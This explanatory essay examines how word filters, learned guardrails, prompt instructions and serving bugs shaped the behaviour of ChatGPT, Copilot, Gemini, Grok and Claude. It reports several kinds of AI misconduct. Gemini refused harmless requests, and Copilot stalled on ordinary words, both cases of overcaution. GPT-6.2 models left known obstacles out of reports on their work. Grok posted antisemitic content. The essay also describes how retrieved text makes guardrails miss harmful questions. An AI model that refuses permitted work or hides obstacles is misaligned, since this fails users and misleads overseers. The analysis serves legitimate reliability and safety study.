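The argument depends on several assumptions. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a model of how the system behaves, a fallback that its designers have proved safe, and a starting state from which that fallback works. If a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop, the shield has no safe action to permit. The shield also needs the system's current state. If that state is uncertain, the shield can track every state the system might be in, as in *Compositional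 shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. A shield that relies on a learned model for perception is only as reliable as that model. Cruise's car responded wrongly to its collision because it had located the woman incorrectly.

If the model of the system is learned from data, the guarantee is at best probabilistic. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield of this kind that is updated while the agent trains. To find out whether a forbidden action is dangerous, the agent has to try it, just as a shop has to release some declined payments to find out whether they were fraudulent. Testing is riskier for a robot, since a mistake could destroy it, while the shop would only lose some money.

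Even a perfect shield guarantees only the property its designers wrote down. A shield that prevented collisions would have allowed all of Waymo's cars to stand still during the San Francisco blackout, including those in the way of ambulances and fire engines.

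## Word lists and filters around chatbots and coding assistants

A word filter, unlike a mask, checks text that already exists, so its designers must also decide what the product does after a match. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT erased its answer and ended the conversation when any of a few people's names came up.

### Six names

On November 26, 2024, Reddit users began asking why ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), an answer would begin, then be replaced partway through by the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Within about a week, people had found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

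Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which lets developers use the company's models in their own software. This comparison is a rough ablation. OpenAI's models could write the names without the consumer app, so the fault very probably lay in something the app added.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* describes a filter that blocked prompts, while Ars Technica describes one that stopped the model's output, which fits the vanishing answers better. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), also said that ChatGPT broke when his name was the answer to a question, so the user did not have to type it to trigger the failure. OpenAI may also have checked prompts.

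Two of the six had complained about false statements. In 2023 ChatGPT's answers listed Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. Hood's lawyers said he had reported the bribes and had never been charged, according to Fortune (2023). He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements that April, and its reporters found ChatGPT failing on his name by the middle of the year. ChatGPT had also generated a false sexual harassment claim against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him (*Not Just 'David Mayer'*).

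Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Nobody found a clear reason for the block on the names of Faber, a television presenter, or Zittrain, who said he had not asked for one. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name caused no error.

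OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it removed the block in early December. The company told The New York Times that the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy, but it would not discuss individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* confirmed that the other five names still failed after the fix.

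OpenAI did not say which David Mayer the tool's flag referred to, if any, or whether the tool was a learned model. If it was, a model's mistake had put an entry on a list that ordinary code then enforced. Techdirt and Ars Technica also disagreed over how much anyone knew about the cause. The timing makes a link with Hood's complaint very likely, but the explanations for Zittrain and Faber are only speculation.

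### Two parts that both work

Suppose a teacher asks ChatGPT to put a class list in alphabetical order, and one pupil is called David Mayer. The model sorts the list correctly, but a string match, code that looks for an exact sequence of characters, then finds the name and ends the session. Neither the model nor the filter malfunctioned. But the filter was presumably meant to prevent false or private statements about one person, and matching a name can't show whether a statement is false or which David Mayer it concerns.

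The value of such a filter also depends on how often the model makes things up. In a hypothetical example, a model would mention a listed name in 1,000 answers a month.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false claim about the person | 200 | 5 |
| Harmless answers | 800 | 995 |
| Harmless answers the filter blocks for each false claim it stops | 4 | 199 |

Without the filter, the upgrade would give users 195 more harmless answers, but the app's filter blocks all 1,000 answers both before and after the upgrade. A test of the filter would pass in both cases. Tests of the new model through the API would show the improvement, but not that the app's users weren't getting it.

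The filter also gave the user no reason for the stop. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the "David Mayer" problem after the fix, the chatbot answered that it wasn't sure what had happened and that it could normally mention any name. A model has no record of a filter that runs outside it unless someone describes the filter in its prompt. Text from a third party could also trigger the stop, so a user might lose a conversation over a name that neither they nor the model had introduced.

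### The list in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, had a much longer list. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the list contained 1,170 blocked words. GitHub had stored them as hashes, numbers that a fixed formula computes from text. The formula is hard to reverse, but it always produces the same hash for the same word, so someone who has the formula and the hashes can hash likely words and look for matches.

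Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*. Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought GitHub had added some entries to avoid embarrassment. Hashing the list keeps readable slurs out of the product's code but makes the rule harder for users to discover.

Programmers noticed the effects in ordinary work. In the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, one user reported as a bug that Copilot stopped working in files containing words such as "gender" or "sex". Another user worked in the fashion industry, where a customer's gender is routine data.

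*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* describes a test in which a developer made a table of Canadian cities and asked Copilot to complete short functions that each looked up one column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education. In the functions for immigrants and transgender people, it stalled each time the next word should have been "immigrant" or "transgender". To check whether less common statistics were the problem, the developer tried the percentage of data scientists, and Copilot completed that function without difficulty.

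The control makes a filter the most likely explanation, but the developer could not see one and tried only a few functions. The two reports also describe different behaviour. The table of cities was presumably in the same file as the functions, so Copilot's prompt probably contained the forbidden words even when it completed the other functions. This points to a filter that checked Copilot's suggestions. In the other report, Copilot stopped working throughout a file, which suggests that a filter checked the prompt. Copilot may have had both. In an FAQ from about 2024, GitHub described filters that blocked offensive language in prompts and avoided suggestions in "sensitive contexts".

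It is not clear what happened to the 2021 list. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, describes a server that screens Copilot's prompts for toxic language before they reach the model. GitHub's *Application card*, in a version available in July 2026, says that suggestions still go through content filters but mentions no word list. It also describes a system prompt that tells the model to refuse some requests. When Copilot gives no answer, the cause could therefore be the model or a filter on its input or output. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024) reports that a complaint about replies "blocked by Responsible AI" had more votes that December than any other open issue on Microsoft's feedback site for Visual Studio, its programming software.

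GitHub runs its evaluations with the safety filters in place, so they are closer to tests of the whole system than of the model alone. They can still miss a bad filter. GitHub compares new models with the current one partly by how often suggestions appear. If both models run behind a filter that blocks every suggestion about gender, no such suggestions appear for either model, and the comparison shows no difference.

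### What filters flag

Companies also use word lists to filter training data. C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, left out every document that contained any word from a blocklist. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, trace that list to a search engine, where it was meant to keep "bad" words out of the suggestions that appear as people type. Leaving "sex" out of search suggestions does little harm, but dropping every page that contains the word also removes pages on sex education from the training data. The list was reused for a purpose it didn't suit, like the data pipeline that Google's engineers copied from What's Hot.

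In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested that list and six other systems on English sentences from the web that mentioned people's gender or origin. Four of the systems were filters for training data: the C4 list (mostly sexual vocabulary), a list of slurs, and two learned classifiers called Dolma and HateBERT. The other three were learned guardrails: Meta's Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The researchers examined 72,659 sentences that at least one training filter had flagged and 257,210 that none had.

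They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The learned guardrails agreed more with the C4 word list (0.25 to 0.50) than with the learned training filters.

Some disagreement is reasonable because the systems are designed to detect different things. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags on sentences that had passed every training filter concerned privacy or intellectual property, which those filters do not check for. But MD-Judge also found 2,948 toxic or demeaning sentences among those that had passed, and three of the four filters are meant to catch toxicity.

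When a company blocks every message that either of two filters flags, the results depend on how often the filters disagree. Suppose each filter catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If the filters always agree, using both is no different from using one. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 96% of harmful messages but wrongly blocks 9.75% of harmless ones. Testing each filter separately would give 80% and 5% in both cases.

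The audit also compared how often the systems flagged sentences about different groups.

| Share flagged | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

By contrast, the list of slurs flagged more sentences about cisgender people (5.7%) than about transgender people (3.5%), because it lacked words aimed at transgender people. The largest gap was in Llama Guard, which flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

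These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text because they cover only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged. The sentences also differ in more than the group they mention. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences for containing a listed word, and many of them may have come from pornography or advertisements for sex. To find out whether mentioning a group causes a flag, researchers would have to change only that mention and run the filters again.

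Human judgments partly support the claim that these systems overblock. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the training filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. But these figures are not general error rates, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences for the disagreement they caused between systems. The students were also deciding whether to keep text for training, whereas guardrails are used to screen messages in a conversation.

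Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the same groups lose text twice, before training and again when the product is in use. Their figures show that the systems' decisions overlap, but they did not train a model on the filtered text or add a guardrail to such a model, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

### Verdicts that change with retrieved text

A learned guardrail can also classify the same message differently when other text surrounds it. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which ordinary code searches for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added documents affect five guardrails: three versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI open-weight models instructed to classify text.

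Researchers had each guardrail judge 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages did not change what the user was asking, but the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guardrails. On average, 72% of the changes were new misses, in which the guardrail passed a harmful question it had caught before. For Llama Guard 4, the most affected, about 240 verdicts in every 1,000 changed, and roughly 215 of those were new misses.

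Researchers tested guardrails that check answers by keeping the answer the same and changing only whether the guardrail also received the documents. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. They labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

A test on bare questions would miss all of this. If the guardrail runs after the code that adds documents, it never receives a bare question in the product, so a team has to test it on questions with documents attached. Testing it in one position also doesn't show how it performs in another. For example, GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five when checking questions and the least stable when checking answers.

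A single document produced most of the effect, and adding more usually made only a small difference, so long prompts do not seem to be the main cause. Random passages also changed verdicts, though less often than relevant ones for most of the guardrails. Giving the guardrails more time to reason, or telling them about the added context, helped only slightly.

A team could instead check the question before adding the documents. The documents could not then affect the verdict on the question, but they would need a separate check. Swapping two lines of ordinary code can therefore change how well a learned guardrail works, even if nobody changes the guardrail.

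### Why companies still use word lists

A word list does not have this instability. Adding documents to a question can cause a false alarm by introducing a listed word, but it cannot cause a new miss because any listed word in the question is still there. The list also flags the same text after a model upgrade, and anyone who can read it can work out in advance what it will block. Running it takes almost no compute, whereas each of the three guardrails in the 2026 audit was a language model with about eight billion parameters.

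An engineer can also add a name to a filter list in minutes, which matters when a company faces a legal deadline. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days. On April 12, 2023, Italy's data protection authority gave the company until April 30 to meet demands that covered the rights of people who did not use ChatGPT, according to Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). There is no evidence that this order led to the name filter, but it shows how little time a company may have. Retraining a large model in 18 days would be difficult and would not guarantee that a false claim never came back.

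Techdirt accepts that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but argues that it can't work for long as more people complain. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objects that OpenAI dealt with a false story about him by erasing him, without giving him a say. He wrote that this emergency measure had been causing errors on his name for more than a year.

Much of the damage came from the app ending the conversation after a match. OpenAI could have withheld only that answer, explained why and let the conversation continue. It could also have checked whether the rule was still needed. Staff can still check a blocked answer, unlike a declined payment, because the model has already written it. If privacy rules allow, they can read a sample of blocked answers and count how many contain a false claim, without showing any to users.

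## Instructions added by hand: Gemini's images in 2024 and Grok's posts in 2025

Unlike a word list, an instruction in a prompt can have a different effect after a model upgrade, because a person writes the instruction but how it works depends on the learned model.

If *M* is the model and *x* is the user's message, a product with a filter *f* returns *f*(*M*(*x*)), while a product with an instruction *r* returns *M*(*r*, *x*). The model processes the instruction along with the rest of the prompt, with no separate step to carry it out, and writes whatever its training makes likely. The instruction's effect therefore depends on that training, and a second instruction or an unusual message can also change it.

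Suppose a company adds the line "match the customer's language" to its chatbot's prompt. One model answers Spanish messages in Spanish. Another does the same, but also swears at customers who swear. Both behaviours fit the instruction, and a team that tested it only on polite customers would find no difference between the models. Side effects can be just as hard to predict. In 2026, for example, a limit on message length made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, worse at programming.

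### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Some users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got Black and Asian people in wartime uniforms. About three weeks after the launch, Google had switched off pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Second, the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

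Many users inferred, more specifically, that Gemini added words such as "diverse" to their requests before passing them to the model that drew the pictures. Google confirmed that it had built the feature on a separate image model, Imagen 2, but Raghavan mentions only tuning, not rewritten requests. "Tuning" could mean further training, which is how NPR (2024) described it, changes to a prompt, or both. If Google did rewrite requests, a hand-written instruction altered the input to a learned model, but if it only trained the model further, there was no such instruction and the case is weaker evidence about rules.

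The first mistake could easily happen with rewriting. Suppose a rule makes the app ask for a range of people unless the user names an ethnicity.

| Request | What Google wanted | What the rule produces |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | A range of people | A range of people |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | What the user asked for | What the user asked for |
| German soldiers in 1943 | Historical accuracy | A range of people |

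The third request names no ethnicity, so the rule treats it like the first. To handle it correctly, the rule's author would have to anticipate requests where historical context matters, or leave the decision to a model. Testing only the first two kinds of request would not reveal the error.

The second fault could also have stopped users from working around the first. A user who got an unsuitable range of people might try again and name an ethnicity, and an overcautious model may refuse that kind of request. However, Raghavan describes the two faults as affecting different requests and does not report that they combined in this way.

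Google had tuned the feature partly to avoid the known failures of earlier image generators. A product that always showed a range of people would do well on tests designed around those failures. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes and evaluations.

### Grok in May 2025

The Grok case offers better evidence because xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot, has confirmed that instructions were involved and has published some of them. Grok replies to posts on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced.

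Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer reported that one user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours.

xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review process, but did not disclose the wording. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much the model contributed. If the new text told Grok to raise the topic in every reply, Grok simply obeyed. If the text described only what to answer when someone asked about South Africa, Grok applied it much too widely. In ordinary code, a programmer would have had to write that condition explicitly, and a reviewer could have checked it.

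This was the second such episode in three months. In February, Grok had briefly excluded sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

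### Grok in July 2025

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Two months earlier, the prompt had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025).

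On Tuesday, July 8, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributed the behaviour to the previous weekend's changes, including the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed that Tuesday.

Three days later xAI gave a different cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to "an upstream code path" had brought retired instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, when xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it had noticed the posts that morning, so the bot kept running for hours afterward, even though the company had earlier promised constant monitoring.

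To find the responsible text, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the instructions and checking how Grok's behaviour changed. It identified three passages:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

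According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused. The same instruction would have produced a friendly reply in a friendly thread, so this was an interaction between at least three things: the instructions, the model and the posts Grok was answering.

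The line that reporters had found in the published prompt was not one of the three passages, but it was already in place when the deprecated ones returned, so Grok had both for part of July 8. xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers on July 15, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* mentions no repeat of the Hitler posts. This suggests that the published line was not enough to cause them by itself, but xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, in the meantime, which may also explain the difference. xAI did not report whether the deprecated lines would have done as much damage without the published one.

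### Was the cause upstream of the model?

xAI's explanation puts the fault in the code that supplied Grok's instructions, not in the language model. As an account of what changed on the night of July 7, this is plausible. But if removing a line stops the behaviour, that shows only that this model needed the line to misbehave. It doesn't show that the line would make another model misbehave.

Most people told to match the tone of a post and keep the conversation engaging would not praise Hitler. How easily a few such lines can override a model's "core values" depends partly on how firmly its training established them. A model trained to resist hateful requests more strongly might have copied the posts' slang and length but not their opinions. xAI did not report trying the lines on another model.

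The lines were deprecated, so Grok had presumably run with them before. If they caused no comparable trouble then, something else must have changed, such as the model, the other instructions or the posts Grok was answering. If they did cause trouble, xAI had good reason to delete them completely. The company did not say when it had last used them or why it had stopped.

The New York Times got more direct evidence by asking Grok 41 political questions through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. The Decoder reports that with the prompts in use by July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Prompts can clearly shift Grok's politics, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, perhaps because its training had a stronger influence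 there. The test also asked each question in isolation, so it could not measure how Grok would respond to a thread full of hateful posts.

xAI soon acknowledged that the model contributed to other problems. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the meme about its own earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". The July 8 failure had created the search results that caused this one, a feedback loop that ran through the web. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows such changes, found that xAI had added instructions against both habits and had later appended "even when asked" to the one about Grok's identity. In a comment in the prompt about the searches for Musk's views, xAI wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025). The new instruction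 was evidently a stopgap for behaviour that the company wanted to change by changing the model.

Outside critics also put more of the blame on the model than xAI had. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Hall thought the changes had made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic content, which such models first learn from unfiltered internet text.

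In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, sixteen members of Congress (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) wrote that there were "clear and significant gaps" in xAI's development and review before release, and asked what checks it had added after May. The question was reasonable because the promised checks may not have covered the July failure. A rule that nobody may edit the prompt without review does not necessarily cover a code update that brings old instructions back. Publishing the prompt did not prevent the failure either, and may have led reporters to blame the wrong line.

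xAI said that, as an immediate fix, it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. It later removed the deprecated code and restructured the system. A filter on Grok's output works no matter which instruction causes the bad reply, but it has the same weaknesses as any other filter.

### The same instruction given to different models

Researchers can find out how much an instruction's effect depends on the model by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the model. Kothari (2026) did this with programming tasks in *ArrivalBench*. Each model wrote data pipelines, programs that keep a table such as daily revenue up to date as new records arrive in batches. Real records often arrive late, out of order or twice. Kothari ran each pipeline under these conditions and compared its table with one calculated from the complete records. Kothari counted a silent failure when the table was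 wrong but the program raised no error.

There were 40 tasks, with five attempts at each. Some models received an extra paragraph recommending that the pipeline first store each batch in a table of everything received so far, adding a record only if it was "not already present", and then calculate the result from that table. In a separate condition, models instead received a general warning that records might arrive late, out of order or more than once.

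In each cell below, the first figure is the share of silent failures among pipelines that had passed an ordinary single-run test and could be graded. The second is the share of all attempts that failed, including crashes and other errors.

| Model | No extra instruction | General warning | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 52.2% / 67.5% | 35.1% / 54.5% | 0.0% / 32.0% |
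| Claude Sonnet 5 (mid-sized) | 48.2% / 51.0% | 10.5% / 44.0% | 54.4% / 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (frontier) | 16.7% / 21.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 6.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (frontier) | 7.0% / 7.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | Not tested |

With the two-stage instruction, the smallest and largest Claude models had no silent failures, but the instruction did not help the one in between. Kothari puts Haiku's improvement at 50.9 points, slightly less than the difference in the table, because that estimate uses only tasks with gradeable results in both conditions. With only 40 tasks, an observed rate of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7.5%, and excluding one type of test that mostly causes crashes raises Haiku's rate to 2.6%.

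A team that had tried both instructions on Haiku would have chosen the two-stage design. If it then switched to Sonnet and kept that instruction, its total failure rate would have risen from 32.0% to 61.5%. Without any extra instruction, the same switch would have lowered the rate from 67.5% to 51.0%. The interaction is 29.5 − (−16.5) = 46 percentage points. The general warning would have been the better choice for Sonnet, but mostly because it turned wrong tables into crashes, which are easier to notice.

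### A safeguard missing from the instruction

All of Sonnet's silent failures under the two-stage design involved records that arrived twice. The model often followed the instruction literally and checked each new record against the stored ones. This works if the second copy arrives in a later batch, but if both arrive in the same batch, neither is in storage yet, so the pipeline adds both. In Kothari's example, three sales worth 425 became four rows worth 675, an overstatement of 59%, with no error message.

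A pipeline can prevent this with a second safeguard against duplicates within a batch, such as a database constraint that rejects repeated identifiers. Only 67 of Sonnet's 200 pipelines had one, compared with at least 97% of Haiku's and of Opus's. Of Sonnet's 67 pipelines with the safeguard, 40.3% crashed on duplicates, but none silently mishandled them. None of the 133 without it crashed on duplicates, but 72.2% gave wrong results.

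Kothari accepts responsibility for the omission, having believed the instruction was complete, and argues that the instruction displaced the model's own defences. The results are better evidence that the instruction was incomplete than that it displaced those defences. Sonnet's silent failures were 6.5 points higher with the instruction than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 16.8. So the instruction clearly failed to help, but it may not have done any harm. Kothari also identified the missing safeguard as the explanation only after seeing the results.

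The difference between models is much better supported. Kothari ran the Sonnet condition three times and got silent-failure rates of 53.2%, 54.4% and 55.5%. But one person wrote all the tasks, and every pipeline used the same database software, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other work. The experiment shows that a company cannot assume an instruction's effect will stay the same when the model changes, even for models from the same developer. It can't show that Grok's deprecated lines would have been harmless in another model.

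### Instructions that reduce omissions

Added instructions can also correct unwanted behavior in a new model. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Citing OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For example, a model might fail to find a file it needed and deliver the result without mentioning the problem. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

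An instruction is a promising remedy here because the models already have the missing information and only need to report it. But the added text is part of Codex, not the models, so a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 would need to add similar instructions and test them in that agent. Results from Codex could overstate how much the models would report in that company's product, while tests without the instructions could make Codex look worse than it is.

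The instructions may also need to change with the next model. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI advised developers in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* to revisit their task prompts and instruction files. A later model might report obstacles without being told to, which would make the Codex text unnecessary. Or it might follow the text so literally that it listed every trivial difficulty, making the missing file hard to notice.

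## Two Anthropic postmortems: sampling code in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic has twice published an account of why its Claude models seemed to get worse when the models themselves had not changed. The first covers August and September 2025, and the second covers Claude Code in March and April 2026. Both contain far more technical detail than xAI gave about Grok, but outsiders can check few of the claims because only Anthropic had the logs and test results.

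### From probabilities to a token

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the software that runs Claude. The hardest to find involved the sampling code, which picks each token from the probabilities the model produces.

If the model gives token *i* a score *zᵢ*, the token's probability is proportional to *e*^(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the code always picks the most probable one. Two cut-offs can then remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the highest, until their total probability reaches a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. The code rescales the remaining probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. These cut-offs depend only on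 probability, unlike constrained decoding, which removes invalid tokens.

Here is an invented example with four possible tokens. The last column shows what happens if a fault drops the most probable one.

| Token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, *k* = 2 | Top-p, 0.99 | Top token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 88.4% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 25.1% | 83.3% |
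| C | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |

### A workaround that hid a second bug

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. This happened only on TPUs, Google's AI chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run Claude. They added a workaround.

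In August 2025 Anthropic traced the problem to rounding. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. The most probable token could then differ from one operation to another.

As a simplified example of how a token could disappear, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4010. In the 16-bit format, numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so the probability rounds to 0.4004. If one operation finds the maximum in 32 bits (0.4010) and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability reaches that maximum, the top token is dropped.

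On August 26 (August 25 in one passage of the postmortem), Anthropic released a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in another operation, approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly. Its designers had accepted that it might make mistakes about the least probable tokens, which hardly matter, but the bug sometimes made it drop the most probable token.

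| | With the workaround | Without the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding mismatch present | Faults hidden (December 2024 to August 2025) | Top token sometimes dropped (before December 2024) |
| Rounding mismatch fixed | Top-k bug presumably still hidden (never released) | Top token sometimes dropped (from August 26, 2025) |

Anthropic was right to fix the rounding mismatch, which was a real problem. But a symptom can have more than one cause, and a workaround that suppresses the symptom can hide several. If Anthropic had fixed the mismatch first and removed the workaround in a later release, the timing of any new errors would at least have suggested that they came from removing the workaround.

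The top-k bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before or after the top-k operation and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, thought it had probably affected Opus 3, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company reversed the change on all three models, then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to 32 bits. Because the corrected code may include slightly different tokens near the top-p cut-off, Anthropic said a few developers might benefit from choosing a new top-p value.

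The workaround and the top-k bug were both in ordinary software, so the interaction was between two pieces of code. This case is therefore weaker evidence about learned models than the Grok or ranking cases.

### Misrouted requests and stray characters

On August 5, a separate routing error began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens of context. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

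This too was an interaction within ordinary code. The load-balancing change multiplied the affected share by 20, but would presumably have done no harm without the routing error. Anthropic did not immediately connect the change with the jump in complaints that day.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server. If the original 0.8% of requests had been misrouted at random, someone who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one being misrouted, but rarely several in a row. Sticky routing concentrated the misrouted requests among fewer people, who each had many of them. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

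The third fault was a plain bug, as far as the postmortem shows. A wrong setting introduced on the TPU servers on August 25 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and some got obvious syntax errors in their code. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters.

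### Why the evaluations missed the damage

Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". After a stray token, the model continues from the text that includes it and can often still reach the right answer. In a coding task, for example, it may run the program, get an error message and correct the line.

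Suppose a model normally passes 70% of coding tasks, a fault occurs in 10% of them, and the model recovers nine times out of ten. The pass rate falls by only 0.7 points (0.1 × 0.1 × 70), or between three and four tasks in a benchmark of 500. Ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that. But someone who gives the model ten tasks a day would encounter the fault about once a day, and might have to ignore a stray Thai word or wait for the model to recover.

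Here the learned model affected the outcome because its ability to recover made faults in the surrounding code harder to measure. A weaker model might have failed more benchmark tasks and revealed the faults sooner. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude recovered, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

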